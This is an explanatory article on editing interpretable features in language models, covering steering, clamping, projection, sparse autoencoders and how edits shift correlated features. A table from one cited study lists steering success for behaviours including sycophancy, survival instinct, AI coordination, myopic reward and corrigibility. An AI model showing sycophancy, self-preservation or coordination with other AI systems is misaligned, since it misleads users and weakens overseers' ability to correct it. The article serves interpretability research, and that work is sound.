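# Editing Interpretable Features in Neural Networks and the Side Effects on Correlated Features

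## What an internal feature is and what it means to edit one

Feature editing techniques change what a trained neural network does by altering its internal representation of a concept, such as past tense or the French language. The edit applies only while the network runs and leaves its weights unchanged. Researchers edit features to test whether a network relies on a given representation and to control its output without retraining it. An edit aimed at one concept often changes others as a side effect, especially concepts that usually accompany the target.

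### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network computes in layers. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, which can be pictured as an arrow, or vector, $h$ in a space with one dimension per number. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers share one running vector called the residual stream. The network first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Each later layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and after the last layer the network converts the total into a score for every token that could come next. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory. Because layers work by adding to this stream, a researcher can also add a vector partway through and let the remaining layers process the result.

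To edit a concept one has to know where in $h$ it sits. The usual working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

The number $\rho_j(x)$ is the degree to which concept $j$ is present in input $x$, and $w_j$ is a fixed direction in activation space. A feature is the network's internal representation of a concept, and on this hypothesis the feature for concept $j$ is the direction $w_j$. The hypothesis summarises many experimental results, but it has not been proved, and some concepts may well need more than one dimension.

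A space with $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model appears to represent many more concepts than that. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder can recover the value of each feature to a stated accuracy. One of its examples puts three features in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that every pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2. When only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers all three values exactly. When all three features are equally active, their contributions cancel, and the layer holds the same zero vector as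 when none is active. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as few features are active at once, but when many are active, a reading along one direction picks up cross-talk from the others.

### Finding the direction

Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions, so each $w_j$ has to come from an estimate. Three methods are common.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept off the activations, using examples with labels. Most probes are linear and work in log-odds. If a concept has probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, so that zero means an even chance. The probe sets

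$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot h + b$$

and training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. An accurate probe establishes that the information is present in the layer. As Sawant and Krejčí point out, it leaves open how the network uses that information, or whether it does.

The difference in means needs no training at all. One collects a set of inputs $D_+$ that show the concept and a contrasting set $D_-$ that do not, averages the activations over each, and subtracts:

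$$d = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x\in D_+} h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x\in D_-} h(x)$$

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this as a widely used estimator. Researchers compute it at several layers and token positions, then pick one of the candidates.

Both methods start from a concept that somebody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from unlabelled activations. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

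$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$, plus a penalty that keeps most of the $f_i$ at zero. Each unit $i$ is a candidate feature, which a person or another model names afterwards based on the inputs that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown, which is a fair description of the encoder.

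An SAE unit therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines when the unit fires, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is what the unit contributes when it fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that training can leave a decoder vector pointing exactly in a concept's direction while the unit almost never fires, because only a few units can be active at once and others are selected instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

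When a method returns a direction, the claims it supports about a feature can be weak or strong. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder does better with the activation than without it. At the highest, an account built from features predicts behaviour in circumstances it was not fitted to. An accurate probe supports a claim near the bottom. The fifth level requires an intervention on the feature, such as an edit, that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.

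### Three edits

Steering, in its plainest form, adds the direction to the activation with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation raises the log-odds from a linear probe with weights $w$ by $\alpha\, w\cdot d$, whatever the input. If $w\cdot d = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 4$, the log-odds rise by 2. This raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but 0.95 only to 0.993 and 0.01 to 0.07. The same change in log-odds can look large or negligible in probabilities depending on the starting point, which is a reason to compare intended and unintended changes in log-odds. The log-odds for any second concept with its own probe change by $\alpha$ times the dot product of that probe's weights with $d$.

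Clamping sets an SAE unit to a fixed value $c$. A team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described the procedure that later work has followed. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, changed one unit inside the reconstruction, and put the error back untouched. Written out, nearly everything cancels:

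$$h' = h + \big(c - f_i(h)\big)\, d_i$$

So clamping is steering along the decoder vector, with a strength that depends on how active the unit already was. Keeping the error term matters because SAEs are lossy. The Anthropic reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so without the error term, an edit to one unit could also have discarded up to 35% of that variance.

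Projection removes a direction. With $\hat r$ the direction scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) applies directional ablation, the version of projection that Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024, at every token position and in every layer. After a projection, the activation has no component along $\hat r$. A linear probe along a somewhat different direction may still detect the concept. Preventing every linear probe from detecting it is a separate mathematical problem, called erasure.

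Clamping a unit to zero is different from projecting out its direction. Suppose two features have unit-length directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an input activates only the second, with strength 2, so that $h = (1.2, 1.6)$. The first unit is already at zero, so clamping it there changes nothing. Projecting out $d_1$ leaves $(0, 1.6)$, which reduces the component along $d_2$ from 2 to 1.28, a loss of more than a third in a feature the edit was not meant to change.

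### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known edit of this kind dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token. One unit in the largest dictionary fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers clamped this unit at every token position to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

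This is good evidence that the direction affects the model in a way that fits its label. Other findings are more relevant to side effects. The unit also responded, more weakly, to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and tourist attractions. The decoder vectors nearest to it belonged to units for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. What counts as a feature also depends on the choice of dictionary. For example, one "San Francisco" unit in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

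The strength of the edit also matters. Interesting results usually required setting a unit to values outside the range it reached on real text, but values around a hundred times its maximum reduced the model to nonsense, such as repeating one token. Templeton and colleagues suspected that out-of-range values were needed because they were changing one unit alone, whereas in ordinary text several units with related meanings would be active together. They did not test this. If they were right, the later layers hardly ever receive an activation in which the bridge unit is turned up and the related units are left unchanged.

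They also compared clamping with a difference in means computed from a few examples. The two methods did about equally well in two of seven cases, and only the SAE feature steered the model usefully in the other five. The comparison favours the SAE because the team chose cases in which feature steering had already worked, and they said that larger sets of examples might close the gap. Whether SAEs steer better than simpler methods is still unsettled. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) finds no clear advantage for SAE steering in comparable settings, while *Steering LLMs?* argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

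### Three things called correlation

The guess about related units depends on what "correlated" means, and the literature uses the word for three different things. Two *concepts* can occur together in the data, two *features* can be active on the same activation, and two *directions* can have a non-zero cosine, meaning they are not perpendicular. All three often hold at once, as they probably do for the bridge and the rest of San Francisco, but none requires the others.

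Two concepts can occur together in text without their features being active on the same token or having similar directions. For example, a text with an opening bracket nearly always has a closing one. But a feature that fires only on opening brackets is never active on the same token as one that fires only on closing brackets, and their directions can be perpendicular.

The encoder alone can cause two units to be active together, even when their decoder vectors are perpendicular and their concepts never appear in the same text. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, texts about the bridge give $(1, 0)$, texts about Alcatraz give $(0, 1)$, and no text mentions both. The decoder vectors are also $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, but the bridge unit's encoder vector is slightly off, at $(1, 0.2)$. The bridge unit then fires at strength 0.2 on every text about Alcatraz, together with the Alcatraz unit.

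The pair $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the projection example, whose cosine is 0.6, illustrates the third case. Suppose $(1, 0)$ represents a chess opening, $(0.6, 0.8)$ represents a chemical reagent, and no text activates both. The overlap then has no effect on ordinary inputs, but an edit that adds $\alpha(1, 0)$ while the network is processing chemistry changes the reading for the reagent by $0.6\alpha$.

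Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turn the distinction between activity and geometry into a measurement. Their effective interference between units $i$ and $j$ is a product,

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ (not the $\rho_j$ of the hypothesis above) is the dot product of the two decoder directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both units are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. They trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In the most constrained versions, the overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Training had pulled apart the directions of units that fire together and let the rest crowd in. A table of cosines for such a dictionary would say little about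 which units interact on real text.

The geometry of feature directions is also only loosely related to which features occur together in the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. Under tight compression, the directions reflected which words occurred together. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" lined up with "December". With more dimensions available, the month directions became closer to perpendicular, although the months occurred together in the text exactly as before. The same team also trained a network to give the compass direction from one large American city to another, on data in which each pair of cities appeared only once. Co-occurrence in this data could not explain the geometry,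 but the cities' vectors still formed a map of the United States because the task is easy to solve with coordinates.

### When a second concept moves

Suppose an edit strengthens the bridge feature and the output of a probe for "San Francisco" also rises. The edit may be at fault. The examples used to find the direction may all have mentioned the city, so the researcher unintentionally added the city too, and a cleaner direction would fix this. The cause may instead be in the network. The two directions may overlap, or a later layer may compute the city from the bridge, and then even a perfectly estimated direction would also strengthen the city. Or the rise may be a correct result of the edit, because the bridge is in San Francisco and a network that wrote about the bridge without giving the city any extra probability would be wrong.

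More than one of these explanations can be true, and we can't distinguish them by the size of the rise alone. We also need an independent standard for how much the second concept should have moved. That standard depends on whether we treat the edit as observing that the bridge is present (conditioning) or as setting it from outside (an intervention). People who want a model to talk about the bridge will welcome the rise in the city concept, but those who want to know what the bridge feature does by itself will consider it contamination.

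## How correlated examples distort the direction that is edited

To see how much of the city the examples can add to the bridge direction, suppose someone estimates that direction from a collection of travel articles. Let $z_1$ be 1 if an article mentions the Golden Gate Bridge and 0 if it doesn't, and let $z_2$ record San Francisco in the same way. The layer represents both concepts without noise, along perpendicular directions of length one:

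$$h = z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2$$

San Francisco appears in 80% of the articles with the bridge and in 30% of those without it. The average activation is therefore $u_1 + 0.8\,u_2$ with the bridge and $0.3\,u_2$ without it, and the difference in means is

$$d = (u_1 + 0.8\,u_2) - 0.3\,u_2 = u_1 + 0.5\,u_2$$

Each unit of steering along $d$ adds one unit of the bridge direction and half a unit of the city direction, even though the two directions do not overlap. Collecting more articles with the same percentages would not help, because it would only bring the estimate closer to 0.5. The edit also creates an activation that the layer never produces by itself. The city's component is 0 or 1 in every article, but one unit of steering sets it to 0.5 in an article without the city.

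The same calculation works for any number of concepts, whether or not their directions overlap. If $h = \sum_j z_j w_j$, then

$$d = w_1 + \sum_{j \neq 1} \Big( E[z_j \mid z_1 = 1] - E[z_j \mid z_1 = 0] \Big)\, w_j$$

Each unwanted concept enters the direction in proportion to how much more common it is when the target is present. The coefficient is $\mathrm{Cov}(z_j, z_1)/\mathrm{Var}(z_1)$, the slope from regressing concept $j$ on the target, and it can change when the two concepts swap roles. If the bridge appears in 10% of the articles, the bridge direction contains 0.5 of the city, but the city direction contains only about 0.2 of the bridge. Many small coefficients can also have a large combined effect. A hundred concepts with perpendicular unit directions and coefficients of 0.05 each together contribute a vector of length 0.5, the same length as the city's contribution.

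### Reading a concept and writing it

A least-squares probe fitted to the same articles has no component along the city direction $u_2$. Its weights $w$ and bias $b$ minimise $E[(w\cdot h + b - z_1)^2]$. Setting $w = u_1$ and $b = 0$ makes $w \cdot h$ equal to $z_1$ for every article, so the error is zero. No other weights in the plane of $u_1$ and $u_2$ achieve this, because all four combinations of bridge and city occur.

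Probe weights are usually less suitable for steering than this example suggests. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the problem for brain recordings. In its simplest case, one channel records a signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights for reading it are $(1, -1)$. But the signal appears only in the first channel, so one more unit of it changes the recording by $(1, 0)$. Haufe and colleagues call $(1, -1)$ a filter and $(1, 0)$ an activation pattern. The two differ because a filter has to cancel everything else as well as respond to the signal.

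Now suppose someone steers with the filter. The distractor's pattern is $(1, 1)$, and

$$(1,-1) = 2\,(1,0) - (1,1)$$

so each unit of steering adds two units of the signal and removes one unit of the distractor. In another of their examples, the means of two classes differ by $(3, 0)$, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$, which puts twice as much weight on the channel that contains no information about the class. These weights are good for reading, since their output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, against 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

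Haufe and colleagues also proved how to convert a filter into a pattern. For a single signal,

$$a = \frac{\Sigma\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot h)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For a yes-or-no label, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes, the pattern simplifies to the difference in means. Applying the conversion to the travel articles therefore gives

$$\frac{\Sigma\, u_1}{\mathrm{Var}(z_1)} = u_1 + 0.5\,u_2$$

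and the city is back. The conversion assumes that whatever the signal does not explain is uncorrelated with it, so it assigns the correlated part of the city to the bridge. Correlation between concepts distorts the difference in means, while overlapping directions and correlated noise distort the probe. If labels for the city are available, regressing the activation on $z_1$ and $z_2$ together avoids both problems here and returns $u_1$ and $u_2$ exactly.

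Noise also makes the probe include some of the city. If the bridge appears in half the articles and we add independent noise with variance 0.25 in every dimension, the least-squares weights contain 0.29 units of the city for each unit of the bridge. As the noise increases, this ratio approaches 0.5, the value for the difference in means. A penalty on the squared length of the weights, which researchers often use to prevent overfitting, has exactly the same effect as adding noise.

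Experiments show the difference between filters and patterns. In a two-dimensional simulation, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) rotates the distractor noise, which turns the classifier's weights away from the true concept direction but leaves the pattern aligned with it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar contrast in two language models, using probes trained on five different subsets of the questions. The least similar pair among the five weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means. This stability is a good reason to prefer the difference in means for writing, but a stable direction can still be contaminated, since the same half unit of the city would appear in every subset. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the raw difference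 in means to trace causes inside the model, and uses a version corrected for covariance only to measure classification accuracy.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on correlated features

An SAE's units can also combine concepts, even though SAE training uses no contrast set. When features are correlated, an SAE can do well on its training objective without giving each concept its own unit.

Feature splitting replaces one general unit with several specific ones, as happened to the San Francisco unit in Anthropic's larger dictionaries. Suppose a concept with direction $u$ always appears in one of two variants, which add $a$ or $b$ to the activation. All three directions are perpendicular and have length one. If the dictionary has separate units for $u$, $a$ and $b$, each input containing the concept activates two units with a total strength of 2. If it instead has units along $u + a$ and $u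 + b$, scaled to length one, it can reconstruct the same activations perfectly with one active unit at a strength of about 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the split, and steering with either unit adds its variant along with the shared concept.

Splitting also occurs in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google DeepMind. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate units for tokens that start with a lowercase and an uppercase "L". They counted a split when adding a unit to a classifier raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Sparser SAEs had more splits. They do not consider splits a serious problem for interpretation, since both units are easy to identify. Splits matter more for editing, because turning off only the lowercase unit leaves the uppercase tokens unaffected.

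Feature absorption is harder to notice. It requires a hierarchy in which a child feature occurs only when its parent does. The word "short" always starts with S, so in an SAE with separate units for "short" and "starts with S", both would have to fire on that word. The SAE can reconstruct the input just as perfectly with one fewer active unit if it adds the parent's direction to the child's decoder vector and keeps the parent unit off whenever the child unit fires.

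Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four units. One feature occurred in 25% of the activations and the other three in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one rare feature occur only with the common feature, still in 5% of activations. The common feature's unit stopped firing on exactly those activations, and the rare feature's decoder vector became the sum of the two directions.

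In Gemma-2-2B, a unit that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not fire on "short", where a unit for the word itself fired instead. The "short" unit's decoder vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial S, about a fifth of the S unit's cosine. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly as much along the probe's direction. Turning it off affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than turning off any other unit. After the researchers projected the probe's direction out of the "short" unit's contribution, turning the unit off no longer had a significant effect.

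Clamping the "starts with S" unit to zero will therefore leave the information about the first letter of "short" intact, and turning off the "short" unit will also remove information about the word's spelling. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases in which the main units are completely inactive and a single other unit dominates.

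Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer units than there are features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single unit on two perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the unit learned only the more common one. They then made the second feature a child of the first, so that it was present in 20% of the activations that contained the parent and in no others. The unit now learned a mixture of the two, and its cosine with the child was about a quarter of its cosine with the parent. The mixture appeared in both the encoder and the decoder, whereas absorption changes them differently.

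We can see why by looking only at activations that contain the parent, where $h$ is $u_1$ in 80% of cases and $u_1 + u_2$ in 20%. A unit along $u_1$ never reconstructs the child, so its average squared error is 0.2. A unit along $u_1 + t u_2$ reconstructs the parent slightly worse but recovers part of the child when both are present. The error is lowest, at about 0.15, when $t \approx 0.24$. This calculation leaves out the constants and the sparsity penalty, but it nearly matches the quarter found in the experiment. Strengthening the penalty does not remove the mixture, because including some of the child does not make the unit fire on more inputs.

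When the second feature was positively correlated with the first, occurring in 20% of activations with it and 10% of those without it, hedging appeared at a penalty coefficient of 0.001 but not at 0.1. Reversing the two percentages gave the unit a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. Steering that unit upwards would therefore suppress the second feature. In both these cases, an SAE with a second unit recovered the two features correctly.

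Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because nobody knows the true features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. They then measured how much further the old decoder vectors had moved in the new units' directions than in random directions. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 units on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging fell steeply with width but was still present in the widest SAE. In a separate test they added a single unit, which came to represent style-sheet links in web pages. The old decoder vector that lost the most in the new unit's direction belonged to a unit for the HTML attribute "rel", which mostly appears in such links. These results are good evidence that hedging occurs in real models, but they don't measure how much of a second concept a typical steering edit adds.

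Changing the width can't solve both problems, since wider SAEs have more absorption and narrower ones have more hedging. A matryoshka SAE has nested groups of units, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. This counteracts absorption but worsens hedging, because the inner groups are narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso adjusted the weight of each group in the training objective so that the two errors partly cancelled. In a toy model with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 left the units almost free of both errors. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary SAEs and standard matryoshka SAEs. But higher inner weights worked better in a test of removing spurious concepts, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

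### Balancing the examples

Based on the general formula, we can correct the difference in means by making the unwanted concept equally common in examples with and without the target. For example, from 100 travel articles that mention the bridge and 100 that don't, we can form 30 pairs in which both articles mention San Francisco and 20 in which neither does. San Francisco then appears in 60% of the paired articles in each group, so the difference in means is exactly $u_1$.

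That discards half the articles. We can keep them all by computing one difference among articles that mention the city and another among articles that don't, then averaging the two. In the additive model, each unwanted concept's coefficient depends only on that concept's own rates, so with ten unwanted concepts we need to match ten rates, rather than collect equal numbers of all 1,024 combinations.

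Balancing the examples also makes probes more reliable. If a layer represented San Francisco but not the bridge, a probe for the bridge could still reach 75% accuracy on 100 articles with the bridge and 100 without, by detecting the city. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a similar experiment, in which the representation lacked the concept but contained a feature for another task. When the two labels were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, as it should. As the correlation increased, both the probe's accuracy and its use of the other feature rose. Mueller and colleagues tested what happens to the edits themselves under controlled correlation, as the section on measurement describes.

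Balancing works only for concepts that somebody has thought of and labelled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes are also likely to find accidental correlations, because activations have so many dimensions. Balancing also needs examples of each combination of concepts, and some combinations may not exist. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) mentions vision and medical datasets in which an unwanted feature coincides perfectly with the label. If every article about the bridge mentioned the city and no other article did, the difference in means would be $u_1 + u_2$. A least-squares probe could not separate the concepts either, because any weights of the form $c\,u_1 + (1-c)\,u_2$ would fit perfectly.

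Many steering datasets use contrast pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the question contributes to both, but leaves anything else that differs between the answers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts for such pairs. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. If a behaviour has a single direction, at most one of these vectors can match it, so the others must contain something extra that a success rate doesn't show.

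Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. This is useful to check before steering, but it doesn't rule out correlated features in the vector. If every pair added San Francisco along with the bridge, the differences would still point in the same direction.

### Denoising the estimate

Another approach is to keep the examples and filter their activations. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They pass the activations of the positive and negative examples through an SAE and compare each unit's average strength in the two sets. They keep the $k$ units with the largest absolute differences, set the others to zero, and reconstruct the activations, adding back the reconstruction error. They then train a probe or compute the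 difference in means as usual.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts for each of six behaviours and an SAE with 131,072 units. The success rate is the percentage-point increase in the share of outputs that match the desired behaviour. The denoised columns show the best result among four values of $k$ between 1,000 and 10,000.

| Behaviour | Difference in means | Denoised | Probe | Denoised |
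|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38 | 46 | 24 | 12 |
| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 32 | 34 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 26 | 16 | 20 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| Myopic reward | 2 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 14 | 12 |

Denoising improved the difference in means by 4 to 10 points on five behaviours and worsened it by 2 points on refusal. These gains are less impressive than they look, because two points correspond to a single prompt and choosing the best $k$ separately for each behaviour favours the new method. With one $k$ for all six behaviours, the average changes by between −0.7 and +3.7 points. Zhao and colleagues also found that success generally fell when they amplified the units that the filter discards, which gives their explanation some further support.

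Better steering also doesn't imply fewer side effects, which they did not measure. Denoising probably does little about correlated concepts, because the filter keeps units whose average strength differs between the two sets. In the travel articles, a perfect SAE would have a bridge unit with a difference of 1 and a city unit with a difference of 0.5, so a filter that keeps a thousand units would almost certainly keep both. The units it discards are mostly those with similar averages in the two sets, which would nearly cancel in the subtraction anyway. Denoising can therefore reduce random error from a small sample while leaving the San Francisco unit's difference of 0.5 in the direction.

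## How an edit spreads through overlapping directions and later layers

Even a perfectly estimated bridge direction can change the city, through overlap or through later layers. One formula describes both cases.

### The first-order change in a second feature

Let $\phi_j(h)$ be the value of a later feature $j$, written as a function of the activation $h$ that we edit. Adding $\alpha d$ changes the feature by $\phi_j(h + \alpha d) - \phi_j(h)$. If the edit is small enough for $\phi_j$ to be nearly a straight line along it, then

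$$\Delta_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ measures how fast feature $j$ changes with each coordinate of $h$, so it accounts for everything the network computes between the edited layer and the feature. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses this approximation to motivate an experiment described at the end of this section. For a linear probe on the edited layer, the formula gives the exact change $\alpha\, w\cdot d$ from the first section.

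A feature's reading can be measured as the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If two directions of length one have a cosine of 0.3, steering along the first with $\alpha = 5$ raises the second feature's reading by $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. Whether this shift spreads further depends on the threshold of the unit that uses the reading. If the reading was 0 before steering, a unit that subtracts a threshold of 2 before applying a ReLU stays off and doesn't pass the shift on. With a threshold of 1, the unit outputs 0.5. In some SAEs, a unit outputs the whole reading once it exceeds the threshold, so it would output 1.5 here.

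The same edit has a larger effect where the second concept is already present. If the reading was 3 before the edit, the output of the unit with a threshold of 2 rises from 1 to 2.5, which is the full size of the shift. Correlated concepts are vulnerable partly because text suited to a bridge edit often mentions San Francisco too, so units for the city are more likely to be above their thresholds already.

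The formula can also fail when units have thresholds. When the reading is 0, both units are off and their gradients are zero, so the formula predicts no change in either. But the unit with a threshold of 1 starts to fire once $\alpha$ exceeds about 3.3. So a gradient measured before the edit can miss features that turn on only when the edit is strong enough.

Accidental overlap is usually too small to activate an inactive feature. In a layer with 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so an edit with $\alpha = 5$ along one shifts the reading along the other by about 0.1. Reaching a threshold of 1 would take a cosine of 0.2, ten times the typical value. Features that are already active would still shift slightly, but large side effects have to come from pairs that overlap much more than chance.

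### Overlap that the network learns from correlated data

Correlated data can produce such pairs, because overlap between correlated features can help a network. Prieto and colleagues show how in their word-list autoencoders, which we met in the first section. With $f_i = 1$ if word $i$ appears in a passage and $f_i = 0$ if it doesn't, and $w_i$ as the word's direction, the network reconstructs the list as

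$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The sum is the interference from other words. If words appeared independently, this would be noise, and the network could do no better than keep the dot products small and filter out the rest with a negative $b_i$. But when words are correlated, the sum carries information. A passage that mentions Lennon and McCartney probably mentions the Beatles, so positive dot products between these words help reconstruct "Beatles".

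The network trained on about 1.6 million passages, each 20 lines or paragraphs long. For "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, the reconstruction explained more than half the variance on new passages but almost none when the network received each word alone. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. In similar passages without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

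Prieto and colleagues also explain when training should favour this solution. Filtering out interference requires directions with a length of about one, so the total squared length of the weights is about equal to the number of features. Projecting correlated features onto a shared subspace with $m$ dimensions requires a total of only $m$. Tight compression and weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore both favour overlap between correlated features. In a smaller test with 12 features correlated in a circle, the ReLU network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference.

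A network that relies on correlated features to support each other would need unusually strong edits to single features, and these would have larger side effects. For example, suppose $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 0.5$ for "Beatles", its bias is −0.5, and three related words each have a dot product of 0.2 with it. With all four words present, the output for "Beatles" is $0.5 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.6$. With "Beatles" alone, it is zero. To get 0.6 from "Beatles" alone, we would have to set it to 2.2 instead of 1, which would also raise the reading for each related word by 0.44 instead of the usual 0.2. Templeton and colleagues suspected something similar when they had to clamp Claude's features above their normal range.

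The autoencoders are much simpler than a language model. They use the same weights to encode and decode, and their only task is to reproduce the input list. Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when filtering gives way to helpful overlap, and they did not edit a language model. Their results are good evidence that correlated data can create helpful overlap, but they don't show how much of the overlap in a language model is of this kind.

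*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between incidental interference, where unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, and structural interference, where the arrangement represents a relationship. In the paper's example, rock, paper and scissors share a plane, like the three features at 120° in the first section. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis. Steering towards rock therefore lowers the readings for paper and scissors but does not affect heads or tails. Projecting overlap away, which a later section discusses, is riskier when the interference is structural, because the network may be using the overlap.

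### Features that later layers compute

Features can also move without any overlap. Because layers add to the residual stream, the activation at a later layer is $h + g(h)$, where $g(h)$ is the total that the layers in between have added. If $e_j$ is the direction along which we read feature $j$ there, the first-order formula splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_j \approx \alpha\, e_j\cdot d \;+\; \alpha\, e_j\cdot J_g(h)\, d$$

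Here $J_g(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The first term is the overlap, and the second is what the intermediate layers compute from the edit. A table of cosines shows only the first term, but either term can be zero when the other is not, and the two can cancel.

For instance, suppose the bridge and city directions are perpendicular, and a neuron in the next layer takes the bridge reading, subtracts a threshold of 1, and adds half the remainder to the city reading. If the bridge reading starts at 0, steering with $\alpha = 1$ leaves the city reading unchanged, while $\alpha = 5$ adds 2 units to it. Attention layers can also carry the edit's effects to later tokens, so a feature may change at positions nobody edited.

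Strong edits can also weaken unrelated features, because most language models divide the activation by its overall size before passing it to each layer. If the activation has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 increases its length to 10.05 and weakens the readings of all other features perpendicular to that vector by 0.5%. Adding a vector of length 10 instead increases the length to 14.1 and weakens those readings by 29%. The first-order formula omits this effect because, to first order, a perpendicular addition does not change the activation's length.

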